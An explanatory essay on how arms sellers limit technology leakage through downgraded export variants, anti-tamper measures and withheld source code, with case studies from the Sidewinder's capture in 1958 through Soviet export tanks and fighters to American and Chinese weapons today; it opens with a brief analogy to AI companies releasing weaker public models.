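# Downgraded export weapons, anti-tamper protection and withheld source code, and how public AI models compare

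## Why sold weapons leak, and three ways to limit the loss

States that build advanced weapons usually sell some of them abroad, where a rival can capture, steal or secretly borrow one and take it apart. Sellers have three main ways to limit the loss. They can sell an export variant, which is built or configured for foreign buyers and is often weaker than the seller's own version. They can add anti-tamper protection, meaning devices and design choices that make a weapon hard to examine. Or they can deliver working software but withhold the source code, the human-readable text that a programmer needs to understand or change a program easily. AI companies now make a similar-looking choice when they use a stronger model themselves and sell a weaker or more restricted one to the public.

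### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The AIM-9 Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of a jet engine. A small team at a Navy test station in China Lake, California, designed it, and the Navy had it on carriers by July 1956 (Young 2021, *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*). Infrared radiation enters through the missile's transparent nose, and a spinning mirror reflects it onto a sensitive cell. The mirror turns to follow the source, and a small motor moves the fins to match, so that the missile heads for where the target will be. One of its engineers told Air & Space Magazine, for its article *Sidewinder*, that the missile had seven vacuum tubes and five moving parts in flight.

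In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the rival government on Taiwan. Chinese MiG-17 fighters flew faster and higher than Taiwan's American-built F-86 Sabres, so Washington sent Sidewinders. Taiwan was the first foreign country to get them, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. The aviation news site Alert 5 dates the delivery to 18 August and the first combat to 24 September, when Taiwanese pilots fired six missiles near Wenzhou and brought down four MiGs with them. (Young puts the fight on 22 September and the MiG losses at between four and six.)

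On 28 September, in a similar fight, a Sidewinder stuck in the body of a MiG-17 without exploding. The pilot landed, giving China an American missile that no foreign air force had owned until that summer. Taiwan had received the weapon 41 days earlier.

Moscow learned of the find and, in the usual account, had to persuade the Chinese to hand over a missile. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (2020), a page on a small aviation site, dates the Soviet decision to copy it to 13 October 1958. That leaves only fifteen days for the discovery, the persuasion and the shipment, so the exact day is less reliable than the year. The sources agree better on what followed. The copy, known as the K-13, was in limited service in 1960, and an improved version went into large-scale production in 1962.

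The Soviet engineers learned a different approach to missile design from the Sidewinder, as well as gaining parts to copy. They had been treating a missile as a small unmanned aircraft steered from outside, which made their designs heavy, complex and expensive. The Sidewinder was light and cheap, and it carried its own guidance. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at the bureau that made the K-13, compared the captured missile to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

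According to a competing account in Air & Space Magazine, the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the Sidewinder so closely that the K-13 carried its part numbers. Ron Westrum, who wrote a book on the missile, names the thief as Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel and convicted spy who had negotiated Sweden's purchase of it. Wennerström did pass on information about the Sidewinder, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the Chinese specimen. The disagreement matters less to a seller than it might, because in both accounts the leak came through a foreign customer.

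The copy then spread to other countries. North Vietnamese pilots fired K-13s at American aircraft. China, which had supplied the original missile, received K-13 technology from Moscow in 1962 as part of a fighter deal and successfully tested its own version in 1967.

### Three harms

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of "critical program information", the US term for the elements of a weapon whose compromise would lead to a loss of military advantage. The directive covers weapons for American forces and for export. Anti-tamper is meant to hinder three things that can follow when somebody reverse engineers a weapon, that is, examines it to work out how it is built or behaves: the development of countermeasures, "unintended technology transfer" and changes to the system itself.

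The K-13 is an example of unintended technology transfer, in which a rival becomes able to build something it could not build before, or could have built only later and at greater expense.

Leaked knowledge of a weapon can help an enemy develop countermeasures, which are devices or tactics that defeat it. An early Sidewinder had a chance of hitting only if the pilot launched it from within about 30 degrees of the target's tail and without turning hard. Young, drawing on Westrum, reports that by the mid-1960s the North Vietnamese air force knew the missile's full specifications through Soviet espionage. When its pilots saw a launch, they turned sharply out of the zone in which the missile could follow, a defence that needed no new equipment. The Sidewinder's kill rate fell from around 60 per cent in testing and early combat to 10 to 15 per cent by the end of the American bombing campaign of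 1965–68. Young also blames the drop on humid air, hot ground that drew the seeker off target, rough handling of the missiles, and American crews who had never learned when to fire.

Alteration is a different sort of harm because nobody has to build anything new. If a seller limits a missile's range in software because the buyer's neighbours would object to a longer one, a buyer who removes the limit has altered the system. So has a buyer who works out how to fit its own weapons to an aircraft without the seller's consent. Modern weapons offer far more scope for alteration than a missile with seven vacuum tubes did, because software controls much of their behaviour.

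### Why states sell anyway

Selling weapons abroad makes each one cheaper, because developing an aircraft costs much the same whether the factory builds 200 or 2,000. A hypothetical development bill of $20 billion would add $100 million to the price of each of 200 aircraft, but $10 million to the price of each of 2,000. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says that selling weapons abroad and developing them with foreign partners lowers unit costs and helps allies work with American forces when they fight together. According to the report, the Pentagon acknowledged that these efforts also put American technology at risk, and that a growing number of countries were able to reverse engineer what they obtained.

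The United States barred the F-22, a stealth fighter, from export, but designed the F-35 for foreign sale from the start, with international partners helping to bring down the unit price. Fang (2026), in *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy*, holds that F-22 production stopped because its costs were unsustainable without foreign customers. The difference in export policy is well established, but the causal claim is weaker. Fang's source is an article on a defence website, the paper gives no production numbers or prices to support the claim, and a government can have other reasons for ending a production run. The two cases show that a seller can decide about export before the design is settled, and that the decision leads to different aircraft programmes.

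The remaining motive for selling weapons is influence. Fang writes that under a US executive order of February 2026, Washington is moving away from selling to foreign buyers on a first-come, first-served basis. It now gives priority to partners that spend on their own defence, occupy a useful place in American plans or contribute to American economic security. A government can reward partners this way only if it has weapons to sell.

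Alliances can also lead a seller to export a stronger weapon than it first intended. After the Sidewinder's AIM-9L model did well in the wars of 1982, several NATO air forces asked the United States for an export version. The resulting AIM-9P combined the body of an older American model with a seeker equivalent to the AIM-9L's. By 1989 it was the main heat-seeking missile of every NATO member except France.

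### Three protections, and refusing to sell

The AIM-9P is a mixed case of the oldest protection, the downgrade, because part of it was behind the American standard and part was level with it. How well a downgrade protects a weapon depends a good deal on whether the seller removes a feature or disables it. A removed feature is physically absent, so a buyer who takes apart a missile fitted with an older seeker will not find the newer one. A disabled feature is still there, but software or configuration blocks its use. Disabling lets the seller use one production line for everybody and unlock the feature later for a buyer who has earned it or paid for it. But the protection then depends entirely on the lock, and anyone who breaks it, or ignores it and studies the hardware, has the full version.

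Anti-tamper protection leaves the capability in the weapon but makes it hard to get at. GAO describes software encryption, which scrambles a program's instructions until the right process deciphers them, and thin opaque coatings on microchips, which make it difficult to extract or dissect the components without great damage. A designer can use both on the same chip. The later directive uses the phrase "prevent or delay", but GAO wrote that the techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and serve to delay or discourage it.

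Withholding source code protects only the software. The buyer gets the compiled code, which the machine can run but people can read only slowly and with special tools. The buyer can operate the weapon but must usually go back to the seller to change it, which also gives the seller leverage over the buyer. The F-35 is the best-known example.

A seller can also decline to sell, as Washington did with the F-22, but this closes only one route. GAO lists three others by which American weapons reach the wrong hands: theft, loss in combat and damage on routine missions. The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4 without buying any. China might still have obtained the Sidewinder if American pilots had done the firing, since an enemy can recover a missile fired at it.

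American policy treats the protections mainly as a way to make sales possible. The Department of Defense's directive commits it to using anti-tamper protection to support the sale of certain weapons while preserving its investment in critical technology. According to Fang, an executive order of April 2025 went further and defined "exportability" as building protective features into a weapon early enough that partners can buy it.

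### How far behind a copy is

The protections act at different points on the road from a sale to a copy, and a sum makes this easier to see. It is a simplification made for this comparison and comes from no official source. Call the copier's lag the number of years by which a copy trails the owner's current technology on the day the copy is ready. Then

copier's lag = *d* + *a* + *c*

where

- *d* is how far the sold version trails the owner's current one on the day of the sale,
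- *a* is the time from the sale until a rival gets a sample, and
- *c* is the time the rival needs to turn the sample into a working copy.

Suppose a missile's export variant is 8 years behind the seller's own, and a rival obtains one after 3 years and needs 6 more to copy it. The lag is 8 + 3 + 6 = 17 years. If the seller had exported its current version, the lag would have been 3 + 6 = 9 years. The table compares these with two other choices, and all its numbers are hypothetical. For the weapon that is never sold, *a* runs from the day the sale would have taken place.

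| Seller's choice | *d* | *a* | *c* | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the current version, unprotected | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Sell a version 8 years behind | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Sell the current version, with anti-tamper that doubles the copying time | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Refuse to sell; the rival gets a sample by another route after 12 years | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

A downgrade raises *d* if the seller has removed the better feature. If the seller has only disabled it, a rival who gets around the restriction brings *d* back to zero, and the 17 years shrink towards 9. Anti-tamper protection raises *c*. Withholding source code also raises *c* for the part of the weapon's performance that lies in software, and it affects *a* because a buyer who never held the code cannot leak it. Refusing to sell raises *a*. If the seller does sell, *a* depends mostly on who the buyer is, how well the buyer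 guards the weapon and whether the buyer takes it to war.

With the real dates from 1958, the sum is very low, at between two and four years. Taiwan received the same model that American forces were using, so *d* was about zero. The rival had its sample in 41 days, and the copy took about two years to reach limited service, or about four to reach large-scale production. No protection delayed the copying at any stage.

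The calculation assumes that the owner keeps improving the weapon at a steady pace and that the copier adds nothing, but neither assumption holds for long. By the late 1960s Soviet designers were working on a K-13 roughly equal to a much later Sidewinder. Their customers did not always benefit. Syrian pilots with K-13s met Israeli AIM-9Ls over Lebanon in 1982 and, in Young's account, could offer no real resistance. Rivals also have more than one way to get a weapon, and the fastest one determines how far they lag behind. Selling a careless ally only an old model does little to preserve the seller's lead if a spy is photographing the drawings of the new one.

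The sum leaves out countermeasures. A copier has to reproduce everything that makes the weapon work, and materials and manufacturing are often the slow part. Someone who only wants to defeat it may need one fact, such as the angle beyond which the seeker loses its target or the frequency a radar receives on. Extracting that fact can take days, while making a copy takes years. The downgrade doesn't help if the export variant and the seller's own version share the weak point, because a rival who finds it in one has found it in both, whatever the value of *d*.

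A protection should therefore be judged by how long it delayed a rival, what the rival learned anyway, and the burden it placed on the seller and the buyer. What the rival learned includes anything that helped it defeat the weapon without copying it. The buyer may get a weaker weapon, a more expensive one, or one that only the seller can modify. Buyers notice when export weapons perform poorly. In one interception, an Indian MiG-21 pilot tried to fire two Soviet-supplied K-13 missiles at a Pakistani Sabre, and neither launched. The export missiles had a wiring fault. Nothing suggests that Moscow intended it, but by the mid-1970s India had replaced the K-13 with a French missile.

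## Soviet export versions of tanks, aircraft and missiles

The Soviet Union sold weapons to its Warsaw Pact allies, to friendly governments in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and to movements fighting for power in their own countries. Many of these buyers received export variants that were weaker than the weapons Soviet forces used. The informal name for these variants, "monkey models", reached Western readers in 1982 through a defector's book, and people have argued ever since about how weak they were and why Moscow built them. The motive matters when judging downgrades as a form of protection, because a seller may strip secret technology from a fighter deliberately, or may protect some of its secrets by accident when it exports older tanks because its own army is taking all the new ones.

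### Suvorov's account

Viktor Suvorov is the pen name of Vladimir Rezun, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978. His book *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982) describes two variants of Soviet equipment, a standard one and a simplified one that the military called the monkey model. Factories would produce the simplified variant in huge numbers if a war lasted several weeks and used up the front-line stocks. In peacetime they built some of each to stay in practice, and Moscow exported the simplified ones to its friends as the latest equipment. Suvorov saw a further benefit in exporting them, since a Western intelligence service that obtained one would form a false idea of what the Soviet army's own vehicles could do.

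His main example is the BMP-1, a tracked infantry carrier with a 73 mm gun. He claimed to have counted 63 features that the export version lacked. A review in the Claremont Review of Books mentions four: the mechanism that selected and loaded the gun's rounds, the electric turret drive, a lead lining inside the walls that protected the crew, and automatic missile guidance.

Suvorov's account mixes a plan for wartime production, a sales practice and a deception, and evidence for one does little to support the others. It also rests on the word of a defector. John Collins, a defence specialist at the Library of Congress, assessed Suvorov's credibility in Reason's *Paper Tiger or Iron Bear?*. Collins accepted that Suvorov was qualified to write about ground forces and their equipment, because he had served for fifteen years, commanded an infantry company in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia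 and spent three years at a military academy. But he doubted claims that nothing corroborated. For example, Suvorov had written that some Soviet missiles carried radioactive waste because there were not enough warheads, and Collins wondered whether secretive superiors would have let "a lowly captain" see such information.

Suvorov also told the West about a Soviet vehicle called the IT-130, with a 130 mm gun on a T-62 tank chassis. Russell Phillips' *Ghosts of the East* says it was completely fictitious. Suvorov is also the main proponent of a disputed theory, set out in *The Chief Culprit* (2008), that Stalin was preparing a major war against Germany and Hitler struck first. None of this disproves what he wrote about export weapons, but the figure of 63 missing features rests on his word and needs support from other evidence.

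### Who decided what a customer got

*Conventional arms transfers during the Soviet period*, Yuriy Kirshin's chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how Soviet officials made arms export decisions. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, decided which countries could buy weapons and which categories they could have. Each agreement then needed its own decree, which the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the state planners and the trading organisations worked out together. Factories and design bureaux had no part in selling, and many designers could not travel abroad in case they took knowledge with them.

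The Ministry of Defence compared each proposed export with the equipment of the Soviet forces. The exported weapon was not to be better than the Soviet one, so the ministry generally did not permit the export of the most modern models. Kirshin adds that Soviet leaders recognised that somebody might seize the most modern weapons and the United States might acquire them. The rule did not require weapons to be downgraded for export. The ministry could approve a tank identical to those in most Soviet regiments, as long as the army had something newer.

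Below that ceiling, a customer's treatment depended on its politics. Members of the Warsaw Pact came first, because their armies were supposed to fight beside the Soviet one under a joint command and needed the same equipment, which they also helped manufacture. They had missiles and aircraft that could deliver tactical nuclear weapons, but Soviet troops kept the warheads. Socialist states outside the pact received almost the same treatment, with less attention to standardisation. For developing countries, Soviet officials considered the political system, alliances, intended use of the weapons and whether the country would stay friendly. Moscow could also suspend deliveries, as it did to Syria when Syrian troops entered Lebanon in 1976 without Soviet approval, although the trade was very profitable.

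The Soviet Union tended to send its newest types to countries in an emergency or with an important role in their region. North Korea attacked the South in 1950 with the latest model of the T-34 tank, but most of what China first received was surplus from the Second World War. The Chinese air force mainly flew the MiG-9 until June 1951, when Stalin approved the release of the better MiG-15 while Chinese forces were fighting the Americans in Korea.

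By Kirshin's figures, modern models made up between 50 and 70 per cent of Soviet arms exports at different times, and the rest were older models, often updated before delivery. Kirshin praises most Soviet arms and holds that Western competitors maligned them, so his admission that some types supplied to the Soviet forces performed better than the exported ones carries more weight. He also notes that the Soviet side often published the performance of exported weapons while keeping most other data secret. A foreign analyst would then have had good figures for the weaker version and poor ones for the stronger, which is close to the effect Suvorov described, whether or not anyone planned it.

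### The T-72, its ammunition and the MiG-23

The T-72 tank is the most useful test case because both the Soviet army and many foreign buyers had it. Two Russian factories built 20,267 of them from 1973 to 1990, according to The Soviet Armour Blog (2015), which draws on the military historian Mikhail Baryatinsky. The blog calls the T-72 itself a "mobilization model" of a sort, with slightly inferior performance. This supports part of Suvorov's account, since Soviet planners did have in mind a plainer tank that could be built in large numbers. But they gave that tank to their own army, which received 5,264 of the improved T-72A model alone.

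Below the Turret Ring, a blog on armoured vehicles that relies on the tank historians Steven Zaloga and Rolf Hilmes, sorts out the versions. The first export T-72 dates from 1975. The T-72A went into service with the Soviet army in 1979, and two export tanks derived from it:

- The T-72M combined parts of the original T-72 and the T-72A. It had the older gun and a plain steel turret. The blog's author considers it the only export T-72 that deserves to be called a monkey model.
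- The T-72M1 had the turret armour and suspension of the T-72A. Soviet factories began building it in 1982, and Czechoslovakia and Poland followed in 1986.

Each of these came in one version for the Warsaw Pact and another for customers such as India and Iraq. Both versions had the same armour, gun, engine and fire control, but customers outside the pact got an older set of equipment, from 1975, for protecting the crew from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This resembles the missing lead lining on Suvorov's list for the BMP-1 and is the nearest thing to independent support for that list.

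It is harder to tell whether export tanks had worse fire control, meaning the rangefinder, computer and sights a crew uses to aim. General accounts of Soviet export tanks describe inferior ballistic computers, rangefinders and night vision. An Iraqi T-72M1 was found to have the same fire control as an East German one, but both were export tanks, so this does not show how either compared with a T-72A in Soviet service.

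Ammunition is a clearer example of deliberate downgrading. Modern tank guns defeat armour by firing a long, thin metal dart at very high speed, which pierces by the force of impact alone. For the T-72's 125 mm gun, Soviet designers produced one such round, the 3BM15, for their own army and another, the 3BM17, specifically for export. At 2,000 metres, the export round penetrated a smaller thickness of sloped armour. This was an easy way to weaken a tank, because the seller could leave the gun unchanged and supply better ammunition if a customer's war became important to the Soviet Union. For the buyer, the better round was a removed feature, because modifying the gun could not produce one.

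The MiG-23 was the Soviet Union's main new fighter of the 1970s. The Soviet version, the MiG-23M, could find targets by radar and attack them from beyond visual range. Moscow considered it too advanced for developing countries and built the MiG-23MS for them instead, which it sold widely in the Middle East. The MS had the radar of the older MiG-21 and lacked both long-range missiles and the infrared sensor that the Soviet version used to detect other aircraft by their heat. For air combat it carried short-range missiles of the K-13 family, which descended from a Sidewinder that had stuck in a Chinese MiG in 1958.

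| Soviet version | Export version | What the export buyer lacked | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72A tank | T-72M | The better turret armour and the newer gun | Mixes parts of the original T-72 and the 1979 T-72A |
| T-72A tank | T-72M1 | Outside the Warsaw Pact, newer NBC protection; otherwise little in armour | 1982, three years after the T-72A; 1986 from Polish and Czechoslovak factories |
| 3BM15 tank round | 3BM17 | Some penetration of sloped armour at 2,000 m | Both obsolescent by 1991 |
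| MiG-23M fighter | MiG-23MS | Modern radar, infrared search, long-range missiles | Both in use in the 1970s |

### Late or crippled

Some writers hold that Moscow deliberately crippled the weapons it exported, and that the defeats of Soviet-armed states therefore prove little about Soviet arms. Below the Turret Ring argues that the T-72s sold outside the Warsaw Pact were nearly equal to those of East Germany or Poland, and differed from Soviet tanks mainly in date.

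The T-72M1's production dates support the blog. Production began three years after the T-72A's, or seven years after in Polish and Czechoslovak factories, so *d* in the copier's lag would be three or seven years. Suvorov himself wrote that Soviet forces abroad, including those in East Germany, received the latest equipment only after five to seven years. Collins found that hard to believe. If it was true, some foreign customers waited no longer than the Soviet army's own front-line forces. Deliveries came later than these production dates, however, and a customer that kept its tanks for ten years fell another ten years behind for reasons unrelated to how Moscow built them.

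The MiG-23MS was a deliberate downgrade rather than an older model sold late. It flew at the same time as the MiG-23M but lacked that aircraft's better radar, and waiting would not have given its owners that radar. The 3BM17 tank round was also a deliberate downgrade, though a modest one, and by 1991 delay accounted for more of the gap. The Soviet army had better ammunition by then and used both the 3BM15 and the 3BM17 only for training, while customers in the developing world could buy nothing more advanced. The T-72M is harder to classify, because its old turret could reflect either a decision to withhold the new one or a factory using up old stock.

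Customers outside the Warsaw Pact seem to have received heavily stripped fighters but nearly standard tanks. A plausible reason is that much of a fighter's advantage lies in its electronics, where one leaked fact can be enough for a rival to develop a countermeasure. Armour plate gives a rival less to exploit, and a tank with a poor turret may lose in combat. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for the MiG-23MS, and Kirshin's remark about weapons falling into American hands supports it.

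Secrecy explains the difference in nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) protection much less well, because filters and linings contain no obvious military secrets. The wish to save money explains it adequately. Polish crews were supposed to fight beside the Soviet army in a war that might turn nuclear. Indian crews were much less likely to fight in such a war, so they could do without the newer equipment.

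Saving money was a weaker motive for downgrading exports than it may appear. Kirshin reports that the price of a weapon taken from the defence ministry included the expense of adapting it for export, so a special version meant extra work. Factories also had nothing to gain from making a cheaper product for foreigners, because the state paid them in roubles for filling its order, whoever received the weapons. Exports made up only 3 to 12 per cent of that order at different times.

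Production convenience explains much of the delay. When industry could not finish an export order in time, planners could take the weapons from the defence ministry's stocks, and industry replaced them with the latest models. The customer got an ordinary Soviet weapon that was some years old, not a downgraded "monkey model". The four years between Soviet and Polish production of the T-72M1 may be no more than the time a factory takes to prepare for a new tank.

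Below the Turret Ring counts nine export versions of the T-72 against five Soviet production models, and most of the nine differ by customer. This looks like the graded system Kirshin describes. It fits Suvorov's wartime motive poorly, because a tank simplified for mass production should have one design, or at most two. Kirshin also says the defence ministry wanted to prevent any country or region from building up forces that could threaten the Soviet Union itself, a motive missing from Suvorov's account. Exporting weaker weapons gives some protection if a customer changes sides.

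### What captured exports taught the West

The journalist Andrew Cockburn argued in *The Threat* (1983) that the Pentagon had inflated Soviet power. He described Soviet tanks as poorly designed, underpowered and prone to breakdowns, with inaccurate smooth-bore guns. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he based this largely on examinations of weapons that Israel had captured in its wars with Arab states. The obvious reply, found in Suvorov's book, is that the Israelis had captured export versions.

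Export downgrading does not explain every weakness found in captured Soviet vehicles. Suvorov defended the smooth-bore barrel as a Soviet design choice, because a factory could make one in a tenth of the time and at a tenth of the cost of a rifled one. He defended the manual gearbox as easier to repair in wartime. The Soviet army's own tanks therefore had both features, and an Israeli engineer who noted them in a captured tank had learned something true about the originals. The Federation of American Scientists records that the BMP-1's extreme vulnerability in the 1973 Middle East war led to extensive debate in the Soviet army, so Soviet officers evidently did not think the losses were only a problem of the export version.

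Anyone who examined a T-72M or a MiG-23MS and took it as typical of Soviet equipment would have misjudged turret armour, radar and missiles. Surviving documents suggest that American planners mostly erred in the opposite direction. In a top-secret paper, the CIA (1977) mentioned reports of two versions of the T-72, one with a 115 mm gun. The T-72 had a 125 mm gun, but American analysts were still unsure of its calibre after four years of production and two of exports. They could only speculate that the T-64B, which Moscow did not export, might be a missile-firing tank.

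American intelligence also recorded exported tanks separately from the Soviet army's own. Ekelund (1977) sent *Soviet Tank Summary* to the director of the CIA in December of that year, with export information listed separately. That information covered only tanks that the Soviet Union had exported directly.

By 1980 the US Army thought its tanks were weaker than Soviet ones. Sandboxx's *In 1980 the US Army feared Russian tanks were invincible* quotes a secret study, declassified in 2014, in which Major General Paul Gorman expected the army to remain "qualitatively and quantitatively inferior" in armoured vehicles and anti-armour weapons. Russell Phillips describes how Western artists drew the next Soviet tank with a 135 mm gun. The real T-80B had a 125 mm gun, like its predecessors, and was largely a development of earlier designs. Phillips leaves open how far a wish for bigger budgets influenced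 the drawing.

If Moscow intended its export weapons to make the West underrate the Soviet army, they had more success with Cockburn, a critic of the Pentagon, than with its planners. Secrecy about the versions kept at home seems to have had a greater effect, leading the planners to overestimate Soviet weapons. This was of doubtful value to the Soviet Union, since an adversary who overestimates the threat builds more weapons. The United States was developing its M1 tank in these years, and Cockburn accused the planners of exaggerating the T-72 to justify buying the M1.

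The West obtained some of the most revealing Soviet equipment outside Soviet export sales, including the MiG-25 that a defecting pilot flew to Japan in 1976 and the MiG-29s that the United States later bought from Moldova. It also obtained some of the better export versions. East Germany had T-72M1s, which passed to a NATO army when Germany reunified in 1990. According to Below the Turret Ring, they had the same armour as the T-72A. A NATO engineer who worked out how to pierce a T-72M1 would therefore also know how to pierce the Soviet army's 5,264 T-72As, and the three-year delay gave no protection against this.

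### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq's tanks in the 1991 war against an American-led coalition included T-72s. By the usual account, the T-72s did not destroy a single American M1 Abrams, even with direct hits. Below the Turret Ring objects that both sides of the later debate about Soviet tanks use the "monkey model", a downgraded export version, to support their case. Defenders of Soviet design say the Americans beat only the weak versions, while those who think the Soviet Union was weak say most of its tanks were monkey models anyway.

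Ammunition is the best-supported cause of the failed hits. Iraqi crews fired a type of round that the Soviet army by then kept for training. Robert Scales wrote in a US Army history of the war that the T-72's gun could penetrate the frontal armour of an Abrams at 1,000 metres with modern ammunition. An American military journal had claimed in 1980 that the gun would defeat any current or future NATO tank at more than twice that distance. If Scales was right, an Iraqi tank with Soviet-standard rounds could have destroyed an Abrams from the front, but only from fairly close range.

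Better rounds would have made each Iraqi hit more dangerous, but they would not have helped crews get close, see their targets or fire first. American tanks had thermal sights, which show an enemy by its heat through darkness and smoke. Kirshin, who almost always defends Soviet weapons, admits that the Soviet Union was "seriously backward" in electronics and miniaturised optical systems. A Soviet crew in a Soviet T-72A would have had some of the same weakness. Iraqi crews had also been under air attack for more than five weeks before the ground war began, which would have damaged any army, whatever tanks it had.

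Iraq's T-72s were also old designs. The T-72M1's armour dated from 1979, twelve years before the war, and the T-72M's steel turret was older still. Iraq also used a locally produced version, the Lion of Babylon, and the Soviet Union was hardly responsible for its quality. The Soviet army had meanwhile moved on to the T-72B, which Below the Turret Ring lists as a separate, later model. The T-72B's export version went to Iran only after the Soviet collapse.

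Iraq did not face the Abrams with the best Soviet tanks or with Soviet ammunition. Its tanks were still similar to many in the Soviet army, where thousands of T-72As had the same turret armour as an Iraqi T-72M1. It is impossible to tell from the war how much of the defeat was due to the downgrade, because no Iraqi unit fought the same battle with better rounds or in a newer tank. The downgrade very probably had one large effect, which was on what happened after a shell struck.

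### What weak versions cost Moscow with its clients

Arms sales depend partly on how the weapons perform in other countries' wars. Kirshin writes that opponents of Soviet exports identified and exaggerated the shortcomings of weapons used in war to make them less competitive and push down their prices. His examples are the T-72 in the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in the Arab–Israeli wars, and the Gulf War, when he says the press praised the American Patriot missile and disparaged its Soviet counterpart. He gives no figures for what this cost, and Soviet prices are a poor guide because Moscow gave discounts to politically useful customers and charged others more to compensate.

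Soviet officials could not easily have answered the jokes about the T-72 by explaining that the export version was an inferior "monkey model", because that would have told every customer that the "latest equipment" they had bought was not the latest. Kirshin instead insists that the weapons were good, and lists the T-72 among those that surpassed foreign rivals in some wars.

Dissatisfied customers had few ways to show their displeasure. In North Korea, North Vietnam and some Arab states, Soviet-made weapons made up 70 to 90 per cent of the arsenal. Spare parts, which contracts promised for many years, "attached" the buyer to the Soviet Union, in Kirshin's phrase. Such an army could not change supplier without replacing nearly everything. It could replace one component, as India did when it gave up the K-13 for a French missile and kept its Soviet fighters. The damage is probably so hard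 to see in the sales record because dissatisfied clients complained but kept buying, at least for as long as their tanks needed Soviet parts.

Secrecy about the better versions also gave buyers reason to doubt what the Soviet Union told them. For most of the Cold War it published little about its weapons and took no part in arms exhibitions or trade fairs. Officials reviewed how this affected exports and revised the policy in the 1980s and 1990s. The Soviet Union and then Russia began to show their weapons abroad, in countries including Chile, China and the United Arab Emirates, and Kirshin credits the change with removing suspicions about the quality of the weapons for sale.

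## Downgraded exports today: American and Chinese examples

Sellers still weaken export weapons as Moscow did, by leaving out features or selling an older generation. Software has also made it easier to disable features. Sellers have motives besides secrecy, too. Washington has removed some features to keep them from a rival and blocked others to stop the buyer from using a weapon in a way that might widen a war.

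### Tanks, howitzers and rocket launchers for Ukraine

The armour of the US Army's own M1 Abrams tanks contains depleted uranium, a very dense metal that helps to break up the long metal darts that tank guns fire. The United States classifies this armour package and leaves it out of export tanks. In January 2023, when the United States promised Abrams tanks to Ukraine, Politico reported that the Americans would remove the package first because of export regulations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Gustav Gressel, a military specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told DW that this was not unusual. Ukraine would get the same variant as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, with armour comparable to that of the Leopard 2A4, an older German tank.

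The uranium armour was removed. The tanks were also older models, which American officials said could be delivered sooner. Gressel still thought the Abrams a good tank, with a good thermal camera and a powerful gun. Ukrainian crews therefore had the kind of sight that had helped American crews in 1991, but lost some protection. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sold MiG-23MS buyers the airframe but withheld the electronics.

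Russian forces captured at least one of Ukraine's Abrams tanks in early 2024 and displayed it in Moscow that spring. The export tank lacked the uranium armor package, so the downgrade kept them from learning how that armor works. Russian engineers could still examine everything the tank shared with American ones of the same age, including the gun, engine, layout and thermal sight. Outsiders can only guess what they learned, because armies seldom publish such findings. Given the tank's age, it was probably less useful than what they could have learned from a new weapon.

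The Americans also worried about capture when they began sending Ukraine M777 towed howitzers in April 2022, so they delivered them without satellite navigation or the associated onboard computers. Guns without these are generally less accurate. Ukraine's army soon installed its own systems, including GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that coordinates artillery fire. Within weeks, media reports credited howitzers using GIS Arta with helping to stop a large Russian force at a river crossing near Bilohorivka, in eastern Ukraine. Removing the computers kept them from Russia, but Ukraine could still fire accurately because it got the same function elsewhere. It could not replace withheld armour in the same way, because adding armour to a tank is harder than adding a tablet computer.

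HIMARS is a truck-mounted American launcher that fires guided rockets. The United States supplied Ukraine with rockets that reach about 80 km and at first refused to send ATACMS, a larger missile for the same launcher with a range of up to 300 km. It also altered the launchers so that they could not fire any version of ATACMS, according to TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn't fire long-range missiles* and DW. All three rely on a single Wall Street Journal report, which cited an unnamed American official.

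The reported aim of the change was to reduce the risk of a direct confrontation with Russia. Refusing to supply the missiles would not have stopped Ukraine from firing any it bought from another country, but altering the launcher would. The change protected the seller against a buyer using the weapon beyond the seller's limits. Its purpose was not secrecy, since a Russian engineer could have learned as much from a HIMARS launcher after the change as before it.

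Gressel said that the United States could reverse the limit if it chose, which suggests a disabled feature. ABC News' *As U.S.-supplied weapons show impact inside Russia* reports that by June 2024 Washington had given Ukraine ATACMS missiles, and Ukrainian officials were asking for permission to fire them at airfields deep inside Russia. By then, Washington was relying on rules about targets, which are easier to change and to break than a launcher that cannot fire the missile. This does not prove that anybody unlocked the HIMARS launchers, since Ukraine also had the tracked M270 launcher, which can fire the same missile.

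### China's PL-15E missile

The PL-15 is a Chinese missile for shooting down aircraft beyond visual range, and Chinese forces have had it since the mid-2010s. The radar in its nose is an active electronically scanned array (AESA), which steers its beam electronically instead of by turning a dish. This radar reportedly resists jamming better than the seekers of earlier Chinese missiles. The rocket motor burns in two pulses, so the missile can regain speed late in its flight, and a data link lets the launching aircraft send it corrections. TWZ's *Chinese-Made PL-15 Air-To-Air Missile Components Came Down Intact Inside India* (2025) gives a reported maximum range of about 124 miles (200 km) for the domestic missile and 90 miles (145 km) for the PL-15E, the export variant in Pakistani service. By these figures, the export variant's range is a little over a quarter shorter.

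A missile goes much farther if a fast aircraft launches it from high altitude at an approaching target than if the target is low and flying away. The published maximum ranges presumably assume favourable conditions, but nobody outside China can easily check that they assume the same ones. It is also unclear how the Chinese engineers shortened the range. They could have removed a feature by loading less propellant, or disabled one by setting a limit in the guidance software. The two missiles may even fly equally far, with only the advertised ranges differing.

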